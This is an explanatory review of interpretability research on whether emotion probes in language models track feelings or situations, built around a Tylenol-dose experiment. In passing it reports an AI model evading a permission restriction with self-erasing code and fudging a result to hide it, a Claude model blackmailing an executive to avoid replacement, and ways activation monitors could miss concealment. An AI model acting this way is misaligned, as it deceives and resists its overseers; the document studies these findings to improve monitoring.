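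If the reading does not follow these changes, the model may not have computed whether the dose was too high, or it may have done so without affecting the "afraid" direction. To help distinguish these cases, researchers could train a second probe to detect doses above the stated limit, using one set of invented medicines, and test it on another set with different names and limits. If that probe succeeds where the "afraid" probe fails, the activations contain the information but the "afraid" direction does not reflect it.

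## If the probe follows the situation, is it tracking the emotion it is named after?

If an "afraid" reading followed the danger through invented medicines, new units and stated limits, it would show that the model interprets the quantity, but not that "afraid" is the right name for what the probe measures. A larger overdose is more frightening, and it is also more dangerous, more urgent, more clearly a medical emergency, and more likely to get a warning in reply. A direction that tracked any of these would produce the same curve for Tylenol.

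The user in Anthropic's prompt sounds cheerful at every dose, so the probe can't be tracking the user's own fear. Other prompts could distinguish between more of the possibilities.

| Prompt | Danger now | User's fear | Time pressure | Warning in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel great, and I just took 16,000 mg of Tylenol." | High | Low | High | Yes |
| "I took one 500 mg Tylenol and can't stop shaking. Was it too much?" | Low | High | Low | No |
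| "The auction ends in two minutes. How do I bid?" | Low | Low | High | No |
| "My pharmacology quiz asks if 16,000 mg of Tylenol is safe. Is it?" | Low | Low | Low | Yes |

Each column has a different pattern, so if a direction tracked only one of these things, its pattern would show which one. A direction could also respond to several at once, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that it does.

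### Emotion directions as a projection of the situation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, sets out two hypotheses about Anthropic's emotion directions. The first is that the model has internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that the model represents situations by features such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is monitoring it, and whether the consequences are reversible. These features correlate with emotion words because people describe situations in emotional language, and an emotion direction would pick up the part that correlates.

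Suppose a model has no number for fear, and its activations hold only three numbers: how dangerous the situation is, how little time there is, and how closely someone is watching. Stories about frightened characters average (5, 4, 1), and stories about all emotions average (1, 2, 1). The usual method subtracts the second average from the first, which gives (4, 2, 0) as the direction for "afraid". If the Tylenol prompt produces (1, 1, 0) at 500 mg and (5, 4, 0) at 16,000 mg, its dot product with that direction rises from 6 to 28, just as it would if the model did represent fear. Changing the third number from 0 to 100 would not affect the result, because its weight in the direction is 0.

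The recipe cannot distinguish the two hypotheses because the researcher supplies the emotion words, and it returns a direction for each one whether or not the model has a matching state. More stories would not help. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion keeps the "afraid" direction from tracking a topic such as hospitals, but a writer who needs a frightened character will usually put something dangerous in the story, whatever the topic. To separate fear from danger, the stories would have to include frightened people who are safe and people who don't notice they are in danger. Peiris reports that the Anthropic team acknowledged that details of the story settings might partly confound its directions, but considers this an understatement because the problem would affect any set of stories sorted by human emotion words.

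The 171 directions also leave most of the activation space unmeasured. They add up to zero, so they span at most 170 of the 4,608 dimensions of an activation in Gemma 2 27B. No combination of emotion readings can detect a change confined to the other dimensions, of which there are at least 4,438. The emotion directions might cover a large or a small share of the variation between situations, so it is unknown how much of importance the readings miss.

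#### Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

Peiris looks for evidence in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document about the model's behaviour and safety that Anthropic published with it in April 2026. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during its genuine attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and rose briefly when it doubted that approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris argues that the rise in "satisfied" is odd if the probe tracks an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing, but expected if it tracks the situation, which had changed from "no way forward" to "presenting finished work". This is weak evidence, because people are often satisfied with a wrong proof when they believe it is right.

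Adding a direction for either paranoia or perfectionism made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Paranoia is an unpleasant emotional state and perfectionism is a character trait, so Peiris suggests that both directions work by making the model treat the situation as one that calls for care.

In another case, Anthropic did not take the emotion probes' names literally. On tasks the model preferred, the emotion readings correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. In the system card, Anthropic attributes this to heightened engagement, not to pleasure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, Anthropic had reported that pleasant emotions went with preferred activities.

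#### Features found without emotion words

Peiris proposes comparing the emotion directions with features from a sparse autoencoder. This network learns a large set of directions from activations alone, without concept labels, so that adding a few of them together approximately reproduces any given activation. Researchers name the features afterwards by examining the texts that activate them.

The system card used such features to study two episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around a permission restriction. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to make its result look less suspicious. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the card gives no emotion readings for either episode, and Peiris asks Anthropic to add them. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strong, the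 structure that matters for safety lies outside the emotion directions.

This would test what the emotion directions miss more than whether their names are right. If the readings stayed flat while the model concealed something, someone who believes that the model has a state like fear could conclude that it is calm when it conceals things. The "afraid" direction might still be correctly named in the Tylenol prompts.

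A second proposal, from Peiris, is to calculate the cosine similarities between the concealment features and the emotion directions, which needs only arithmetic. The system card makes this comparison for a feature for unsafe and risky code. The ten closest emotion directions are all unpleasant and intense, with cosine similarities of about 0.13, so about 1.7 per cent (0.13 squared) of the feature's squared length lies along any one of them.

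Researchers could run the Tylenol prompts and list the features that change as the dose rises. If one of these features also responds to overdoses in dry clinical notes but not to a character lost in a dark forest, it represents something narrower than fear. Researchers could then subtract that feature's direction from the "afraid" direction and see how much the "afraid" response still rises with the dose. But feature names are also human judgements, so a feature called "overdose" would need the same scrutiny as a direction called "afraid".

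A few emotion words may correspond to many features. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) used texts for just eight emotions and found 310 emotion-related features out of 16,384, because each text activated dozens of them. How the emotions grouped together also depended on how Glover processed the features. Awe was close to hope and joy in the first comparison, but closest to grief, fear and rage after Glover kept only the distinctive features. A name that seems obvious in one analysis may therefore look wrong in another.

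### Reasons to keep the emotional name

Anthropic argues that a model trained to predict human writing needs some grasp of emotion, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. An emotion also summarises many different situations that lead to the same kind of behaviour. The "desperate" direction was active when an executive in a fictional company begged a colleague to keep an affair quiet, when Claude's code kept failing its tests, and when Claude was running out of its token budget. These situations have little in common except that a person in them might feel desperate.

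Peiris could answer that they also have narrowing options in common. That description is about as general as "desperate", and the disagreement becomes partly about words, because human emotions are responses to kinds of situation. The two hypotheses differ most clearly when the situation stays the same and the emotion changes. Two climbers can stand on the same ledge, one terrified and the other thrilled. If an "afraid" direction reads much higher for the terrified climber, it tracks something about the climber as well as the ledge.

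Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, propose a test of this sort for models. They define functional welfare as welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. To justify attributing such a state, they check whether several measures of it agree and whether it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. They also fine-tune a model to shift the state and check whether the fine-tuned model still differs from the original when both have the same conversation history.

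In preliminary results, Jhaveri and colleagues found that rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers was enough to raise several indicators of frustration and make the model break more rules. Fine-tuning it on its own narrated solutions lowered both, even when the conversation history was identical. The model's state must therefore depend on more than the text of the conversation. But the fine-tuned model may represent the same conversation as a different situation, such as a puzzle that is going normally, so the results are still compatible with the situational account.

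#### What the arrangement of emotions can show

Anthropic's directions are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, with similar emotions close together. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same arrangement in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. The main axis of variation at each model's best layer correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

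This arrangement gives only limited support to the emotional names. Situations that frighten people resemble situations that make them nervous, and neither kind resembles a birthday party, so directions that represented only situations would be arranged in roughly the same way.

Intensity was less reliable than pleasantness. van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus and Gemma each write nine stories per emotion, then tested both models on both sets. With Apertus's stories, the second axis correlated with human ratings of arousal at no more than 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's stories, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. The researchers suggest this is because Gemma wrote more about bodily arousal. With so few stories per emotion, the difference could also be luck, since a set that happened to convey arousal well would help both models equally. Intensity is much of what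 distinguishes fear from sadness, so an "afraid" direction built from stories that convey little arousal could be closer to "something bad is happening".

The result also depends on the layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, with the stories from Apertus, the main axis no longer matched pleasantness by layer 18 of 42, and the correlation later recovered only to about 0.2. Researchers who followed Anthropic's example and read this model two-thirds of the way through its layers would be using a layer where pleasantness was no longer the main difference between emotions.

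Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether models use emotion directions when they judge whether a text is positive or negative. They built eight directions in each of two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, from Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. A classifier given only a tweet's scores on the eight directions identified its sentiment correctly 89 per cent of the time for one model and 91 per cent for the other.

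The researchers then removed the whole space spanned by the eight directions from the activations and measured how much worse the models did at the task. For comparison, they removed random spaces with the same number of dimensions. Removing an emotion space can change the activations by a different amount than removing a random space, so for each text they adjusted how much of the emotion space they removed until the two changes were about equally large. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing a random one in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

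Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism, since the directions may share general information about sentiment with many other directions. For the Tylenol prompts, a name such as "unpleasant" therefore has better support than "afraid". Plotting the probes for several unpleasant emotions against the dose would test this. If "disgusted" and "ashamed" rise as much as "afraid", the curve is evidence that the "afraid" probe responds to bad news in general.

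### A reading taken just before the reply

At each token, a language model computes what it needs to predict the next one. Within the user's message, it predicts the user's next words, but at the start of the assistant's turn, where Anthropic took its readings, it predicts the first words of the answer. The "afraid" reading there may reflect the alarm that a character like Claude would express, as well as the user's danger and the coming warning.

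One of Anthropic's own examples suggests that the probes track the upcoming reply. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" direction became active before and during Claude's empathetic answer. The reading matched the tone of the answer, since nothing in the user's complaint was loving. Anthropic likewise describes the Tylenol readings as tracking Claude's reaction to the scenario. On this interpretation, "afraid" can rise while the user feels wonderful, because the reading does not track the user's feelings.

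Researchers could hold the reply constant to see how much it contributes. They might end every Tylenol prompt with "Reply only with the word 'received'" and keep only the cases where the model does so. If the "afraid" reading still rises with the dose, the words of the reply cannot be the cause, though the model may have prepared a warning and then suppressed it. Researchers could also measure at several earlier points, such as the end of the sentence that states the dose. A rise there would occur before the model began its answer. Finding no rise would prove little, since Anthropic found weaker correlations at the end of the user's message in its other scenarios too.

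The kind of text used to build the directions can matter as much as the point at which researchers read them. Jeong compared directions built while a model read emotional passages with directions built while it wrote emotional text. The two methods' arrangements of the emotions had a correlation of only 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.091 in Mistral 7B. Versions of the writing method that differed in eight details, including the token position and the layer, agreed even less, at 0.02 to 0.03. Anthropic built its directions from finished stories but applied them when Claude was about to write. If Claude resembles Mistral, a direction for "afraid" built from Claude's own alarmed replies could behave quite differently in the same prompts.

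### What the directions find in ordinary text

Hollowell examined what the directions in Gemma 2 27B respond to outside the stories, using 47,274 documents with 25.1 million tokens. For each of the 171 directions, Hollowell found the token with the highest reading. For 90 directions (52.6 per cent), that token carries no concept of its own.

| Token with the highest reading | Share of the 171 directions |
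|---|---|
| Bare numeral | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 11.7% |
| Function word | 6.4% |

Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so this is partly a general property of extreme readings. The high share of numerals matters because the experiment changes only a numeral, but these peaks are no evidence that the directions respond to quantities. One of the sources was a collection of chatbot conversations in which every name had been replaced by a code such as NAME_1, and the peak fell on the digit in the code, in sentences like "NAME_1 was overjoyed". The digit is part of a person's name, and its size means nothing. This fits the 36 emotions affected, which include embarrassment, humiliation, outrage and gratitude and all depend on how one person regards another.

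The location of a peak may also be less arbitrary than it looks. Hollowell cites earlier research showing that models partly summarise the sentiment of a passage at uninformative positions such as punctuation and names. The peaks could be such summaries or artefacts of the name codes. Hollowell suggests removing the emotion directions only at those positions and checking whether the rest of the passage still gives emotional readings.

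The content of the passages is more direct evidence of whether the names fit. Sixteen directions for kinds of fear each had a list of 20 top passages, but only 72 distinct peaks filled the 320 places. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, and so did "on edge" and "unnerved". Hollowell describes the whole family as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". At the extremes, these directions respond to the bodily signs of alarm and hardly distinguish one kind of fear from another. A message about an overdose could produce a high reading partly because it suggests a body in trouble.

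Most of the passages that scored highest for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. They included negations such as "didn't", and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both. On average, however, all 171 directions gave higher readings on their own stories than on ordinary text. The median gap was 2.08 standard deviations and the smallest was 1.01, though some gap is expected because the directions came from those stories.

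### Why twelve scenarios failed and a template might not

None of the intended emotions had the highest reading in Hollowell's 12 scenarios, apparently because each direction has its own baseline, or offset. To see where an offset comes from, write an activation as m + s, where m is common to nearly all texts and s is specific to this one. The projection onto a direction v is then

v·(m + s) = v·m + v·s.

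The term v·m is the offset. Suppose the "afraid" probe reads 4 in a harmless scenario and 7 in a dangerous one, while the "playful" probe reads 12 and 10. "Playful" is higher in both scenarios, even though "afraid" rose with the danger and "playful" fell.

Subtracting each direction's average over the scenarios, as Hollowell did after the first test failed, leaves "afraid" at 1.5 and "playful" at −1 in the dangerous scenario. The intended emotion then ranked among the top 15 in all 12 scenarios, while chance would put it there in about one. But this standard was looser than the original one, which required first place. Gemma's family of fearful and overwhelmed emotions has 29 members, so 14 near-synonyms could have ranked above the intended emotion. In Hong's test on Llama, the intended emotion ranked first nine times out of 12, but this was easier because the test ranked only 12 directions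 instead of 171.

A numerical template largely avoids the problem, because subtracting the projection at 500 mg from the projection at 16,000 mg removes the offset, v·m. The offset still matters when comparing two probes, because an "afraid" curve above a "calm" curve doesn't show that Claude's state at 16,000 mg is more "afraid" than "calm". It can also affect changes in cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the activation. Suppose "afraid" starts at −0.050 and "calm" at 0.050. If the activation grows 10 per cent longer while both projections stay the same, "afraid" rises to about −0.045 and "calm" falls to about 0.045. A change in length can't change the sign of a reading, so a curve that crosses zero must have another cause.

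### What a misnamed direction would mean for monitoring

Anthropic proposed using the emotion directions as an early warning. A spike in "desperate" or in panic could trigger closer scrutiny of what the model writes. Because desperation can arise in many situations, watching for it might work better than using a list of specific bad behaviours.

For some purposes, the direction's name would hardly matter. A service for detecting users who had taken an overdose would do better with a direction that tracked danger than with one that tracked fear, since the user in Anthropic's prompt isn't afraid. The service would need to correct for offsets by measuring each direction on ordinary messages first, and to average over a passage instead of relying on one token. It would also produce some false alarms. If readings on ordinary text followed a bell curve, a threshold set at the average level of a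 direction's own stories would flag about 2 per cent of ordinary readings for the median direction in Gemma and about 16 per cent for the weakest.

The name matters much more when a developer monitors the model itself. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that as models improve, they do more of their thinking without writing it out, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, and lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the behaviour that Anthropic has to investigate.

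Peiris expects emotion directions to fail when a model is concealing something. If a model can hide a violation while the features that correlate with human emotion words stay the same, a monitor built on "desperate" and "afraid" will give normal readings throughout. Developers who took the names literally could mistake these readings for evidence that the model was calm and had nothing to hide.

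A tool that does not start from a list of emotions could reduce this risk. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. That belief is about the situation, and none of the usual emotion words would describe it.

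The same method might describe the activation on the Tylenol prompts as fear, an overdose, or a warning the model is about to give. Its wording would be useful but inconclusive evidence. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a model that learned to write from people may, like them, use emotional words for a situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, including changing the prompt.

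## Do models act on the quantity, and does the probed direction play a part?

A model whose "afraid" reading rises with the dose of Tylenol may still give the wrong advice about that dose, or may give the right advice without using the "afraid" direction. Researchers have tested what models do with quantities and, separately, have altered emotion directions to see how behaviour changes. No published experiment appears to have checked whether a dose affects the reply through the "afraid" direction.

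### Advice about over-the-counter medicines

*Can I Take Another Dose?* uses DoseBench, a set of 230 questions of the kind people ask online about acetaminophen (the drug in Tylenol) and ibuprofen. Two annotators used the product labels to mark each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or ambiguous. Most of the ambiguous questions leave out something essential, such as the time of the previous dose. Eight models answered every question five times, and each model was scored on its most common answer.

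The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8 to 62.2 per cent, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 49.6 per cent. They approved between 14.0 and 60.5 per cent of the prohibited doses. In one question from Reddit, the user planned to take two 2,000 mg doses of paracetamol a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this because it checked only the daily total of 4,000 mg, which is the general maximum. Each dose was twice the benchmark's single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

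A low rate of false approvals can hide other mistakes. GPT-5.6-terra approved only 14.9 per cent of the prohibited doses, but it correctly rejected just 48.2 per cent and treated most of the others as ambiguous. Adding the label's dosing facts to the prompt raised accuracy in all eight models, but only by a median of 3.7 points, so ignorance of the limits was not the main difficulty. With those facts, false approvals became more common in three models and less common in three.

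GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.4-mini were the newest models in the test, and the other six date from 2024. None is a current flagship or a Claude model, so the test is a poor guide to how the best models now behave. The results are more relevant to the small open models in which researchers have tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiment.

These failures can occur even when the "afraid" curve is perfectly smooth. Suppose a probe's reading is the base-10 logarithm of the dose in milligrams, and the model warns whenever the reading passes some threshold. With a threshold of 3.0, the model warns above 1,000 mg, which is correct for a single dose. With a threshold of 3.6, it warns only above about 4,000 mg and approves 2,000 mg. The readings and their rank correlation with the dose are the same in both cases. A rising curve shows that the model orders the doses, but the dose at which it starts warning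 depends on how later layers use the reading.

A fixed threshold on the dose wouldn't be enough anyway. Taking 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol is within the label's limits six hours after the last dose, but not two hours after. To reflect this, the probe's reading would have to fall as the time since the last dose increased.

However, a fear probe could respond smoothly to dose, with no jump at the limit, and still track danger well. Labels need a cutoff somewhere, but 1,100 mg is hardly more frightening than 1,000 mg. A model that used only such a probe would still get many DoseBench questions wrong.

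### Comparing numbers in patient records

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, separately tested the numerical skills that such advice requires. They asked 17 models 1,624 questions about the vital signs of real hospital patients, each with up to 50 sets of measurements. Some questions required the model to find a value or do arithmetic. Comparison questions asked when a measurement first crossed a threshold or reached its highest or lowest value, and counting questions asked how many records met a condition.

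| Accuracy (%) | Finding a value | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 60.8 | 18.4 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5, records written like clinical notes | 98.8 | 93.5 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

The first three rows are for records in a structured format. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Hong's reproduction, nearly always found a number but seldom compared numbers correctly, so it is a questionable model in which to look for a probe that depends on comparing a dose with a limit. However, this test is much harder than the Tylenol prompt because the model must search many records and give the exact time.

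GPT-5 is a better guide to what Claude could do because it came out within two months of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both companies have since released stronger models. GPT-5's accuracy fell when the same measurements appeared in the style of clinical notes. In a separate check of the counting questions, Nguyen and colleagues traced most of the errors to abbreviations and missing units, and found that changes in punctuation made little difference. A numerical template that leaves out "mg" may therefore test whether the model can guess the unit as much as whether its probe follows the dose.

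### Choices between points and stated pain

A prompt can state the intensity of pain or pleasure directly, whereas a dose has to be interpreted before it can seem dangerous. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) used such prompts with Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each choice worth that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, and in others, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The prompt gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, starting from "extremely mild". They sampled 50 answers at each intensity.

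| Stated consequence | Chose 2 | Chose 3 | Clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 494 | 0 | 498 |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 393 | 2 | 399 |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 486 | 4 | 497 |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 1 | 397 | 400 |

Any numbered pain, even 1 out of 10, made the model avoid choosing 3. For pleasure, the format mattered far more than the intensity. The model gave up a point for almost any numbered pleasure but almost never for one described in words, even "exhilarating". It evidently did not convert both formats into one scale of pleasure and weigh that against the points. The numbered prompts also explain what 0 and 10 mean, so the explanation, rather than the digits, may have caused the difference.

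Intensity barely affected the choices, but Bianco and Shiller could read it from the activations. Their best probes just before the answer explained 80 per cent of the variance in numbered pain and 83 per cent in numbered pleasure. These figures may be too high, because Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts, and the template has only ten intensities each for pain and pleasure. If the figures are roughly right, a model can represent a graded quantity while its behaviour depends only on whether the prompt mentions pain.

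They then intervened on a direction from pain to pleasure, built by subtracting the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts. They measured the effect as the model's score for answering 2 minus its score for answering 3. Without the intervention, the difference was 1.25, which corresponds to a 78 per cent chance of answering 2 if 2 and 3 are the only options. The table shows the results of intervening at the last layer they studied.

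| Intervention | Score for 2 minus score for 3 | Chance of 2 over 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Adding 200 units of the direction | 2.19 | 90% |
| Subtracting 200 units | −0.31 | 42% |
| Removing the activation's component along it | 1.125 | 75% |
| Replacing the whole activation with the pain or pleasure average | 1.25 | 78% |

Small additions had no measurable effect. By comparison, adding 200 units of a direction constructed to favour the token "2" over "3" raised the difference by almost 50. The pain-pleasure direction can therefore affect the choice, but only weakly, and the model hardly relies on it at this point.

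That conclusion applies only to the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. Attention in later layers can still carry information from the words about pain to the final token, which would make up for anything the researchers removed or replaced there. Averages are also a crude replacement, since no single prompt produces the average activation.

### Steering in Claude and in Llama

For Claude, the main evidence that emotion directions affect behaviour comes from steering. Anthropic asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and added an emotion direction while it read one of the options. Pleasant emotions made the option more attractive. Hong, who compared the Llama results with Anthropic's plots, gives an average change in Elo rating of +212 for "blissful" and −303 for "hostile". Under the usual Elo formula,

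chance of being preferred = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400)).

If the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, a gain of 212 points would raise that rate to 77 per cent, and a loss of 303 would lower it to 15 per cent. Across 35 emotions, the more closely an emotion's reading correlated with preference, the more steering along that emotion's direction tended to change preference (r = 0.85).

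Steering also affected behaviour with higher stakes. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 read company emails revealing that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction increased that rate, and adding "calm" reduced it. Stronger steering can also produce a different kind of behaviour. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

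*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along emotion directions changed the output of every model tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The steering also had side effects, including Chinese text from Qwen models and emoji from Gemma.

In Hong's steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, steering had the opposite of the expected effect on preferences, and only 3 of 35 emotions moved the ratings as expected. Hong argues that this is not a bug, because an earlier run with the same code and model produced the expected sign for all ten emotions tested. That run used four categories of activity: helpful, engaging, neutral and aversive. The full run added social, self-curious, misaligned and unsafe activities. Hong's explanation is that steering towards a pleasant emotion makes helpful activities more attractive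 but makes aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones much less attractive, so the average falls when enough of the activities are of these three kinds.

The arithmetic can work. The change in average rating for "grateful" went from +0.5 in the earlier run to −4.5 in the full one, while the share of aversive, misaligned or unsafe activities went from a quarter to three-eighths. Suppose that steering lowers the rating of each of these by L points and raises every other rating by G points, in both runs. Then

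0.75G − 0.25L = 0.5 and 0.625G − 0.375L = −4.5,

which gives a G of about 10 and an L of about 30. Hong could check this prediction by calculating the average change for each category, which the report does not give. Even if it holds, it leaves the difference from Claude unexplained, because Anthropic used all eight categories and still found that pleasant emotions raised the average.

Hong's explanation for the small size of Llama's changes is less convincing. Hong says Llama has weaker preferences, so steering changes the probability of choosing an option only slightly. But the same push should have more effect on a weak preference. A small push to the difference between two options' scores changes the probability p of choosing one of them in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.09 when p is 0.9. Llama's ratings do span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's,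 but that is far less than the 46-fold difference between the change for "blissful" in Claude and the change for "content" in Llama. Steering probably moved Llama's scores much less, perhaps because Hong steered at a single layer, while Anthropic may have used several.

Hong does not report steering along random directions either. If steering by this amount in any direction lowered ratings by a point or two, some small gains would have turned into losses, and the count of 3 out of 35 would be misleading. But a constant loss could not have reversed the correlation, because subtracting the same number from every change does not change a correlation. Khan and colleagues did test random directions when they steered sentiment judgements in small Qwen models. Their direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions until they removed patterns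 found in neutral text from it.

### Why steering does not show how the dose acts

Even a clear steering result leaves open whether a number in the prompt acts through the direction. Suppose that the strength of a model's warning depends on the dose in two ways, one of them through the "afraid" reading:

reading = c × dose

warning = a × dose + b × reading.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of a + bc. The dose curve provides evidence about c, and steering provides evidence about b, but neither measures a. Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.2, so bc is 0.1. The whole effect of the dose then passes through the reading if a is 0, but only a tenth of it does if a is 0.9. The dose curve and the steering result would be the same in both cases.

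Steering strength also matters. Hong reports that Anthropic steered with half the average length of an activation. The cosine similarities for the numerical prompts stayed within about 0.08 of zero, so varying the number moved the activation along an emotion direction by at most about 0.16 of its length. Steering moved it at least three times as far. A direction that changes behaviour when steered that strongly may have little effect at the levels a dose produces, just as the small additions had little effect in Gemma.

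In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates settled from unsettled outcomes, because people tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. They found a direction using one set of prompts, and it separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts. A reading one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, but this difference fell to 5 francs, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after they controlled for other differences between the prompts. Steering along the direction had no consistent effect on wagers. Pushing one way raised the average wager by 7 francs and pushing equally hard the other way raised it by 12, while the median change was zero both times.

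A single probed direction can also combine features that affect the model's answer with features that barely do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 features from the model's activations changed 13 per cent of answers when the features ranked high on both lists, 6 per cent when they ranked high only by probe weight, and 1 per cent when they were chosen at random. The features that ranked high only by probe weight had the largest effect on the probe's own reading. An "afraid" reading might likewise rise with the dose mostly because of features that have little influence on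 the reply.

In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a very small model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. A probe for each number's value explained 98.1 per cent of the variance. But the model compared numbers along a different direction, whose cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.216. Changing an activation along that direction affected which number the model selected.

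### Swapping the part that the dose changes

Researchers could test whether the dose acts through the direction by copying the "afraid" reading from a prompt with one dose into a prompt with another, leaving everything else unchanged. The basic method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on both, then run it again on the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

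Editing a model's activations can change its answers about plain numbers. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. When they copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations encoded that the first number was larger, and the model then took the first number from its own prompt. Copying only the component along a single direction also changed which number the model picked, even though the activations for different numbers lie along a curve. Earlier, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) showed that moving activations along suitable directions changes the quantity a model states.

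For Tylenol, one could use doses of 2,000 and 8,000 mg. Written with commas, these differ by only one token in Llama 3, so the two prompts line up. Each prompt would end with a question such as "Do I need medical help now? Answer yes or no." The outcome would be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", which can change even when the answer does not. This difference must depend on the dose. If a model gives the same warning at every dose, just as Gemma avoided every level of pain, there is no effect of dose to explain.

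The swap changes only the component along the "afraid" direction. If v is that direction scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h(2,000) + [v·h(8,000) − v·h(2,000)]v.

In the earlier invented example, the activations are (2, 2, 3) at 2,000 mg and (2, 3, 4) at 8,000 mg, and the direction is (3, 0, 4). Scaling the direction to length 1 gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the two readings are 3.6 and 4.4. The swap adds their difference, 0.8, times (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the first activation, which gives (2.48, 2, 3.64). The "afraid" reading is now 4.4, the same as at 8,000 mg, while everything perpendicular to the direction still comes from the 2,000 mg prompt.

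Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is normally −2 at 2,000 mg and 4 at 8,000 mg, and the swap raises the value at 2,000 mg to −0.5. The swap then reproduces 1.5 of the 6 points, or a quarter of the dose's effect. Unlike ordinary steering, the swap moves the activation along the direction only as far as changing the dose would.

In "I just took 8,000 mg of Tylenol", the numeral comes before the drug's name, so the activation at the numeral cannot yet reflect the danger. The swap along the "afraid" direction therefore belongs at the tokens from "Tylenol" to the start of the reply. Copying the entire activation at the numeral would test whether the number affects the reply through that position and layer.

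### Removing the direction

Researchers can also set the "afraid" reading to the same value in every prompt, such as its average over all doses, and measure how much the warning still changes with the dose. Setting it to zero would be riskier, because the normal reading may be far from zero, and the model might then respond to an unusual activation instead of the missing danger. If "yes" minus "no" normally rises by 6 points and still rises by 5 with the reading held constant, most of the dose's effect does not depend on the direction.

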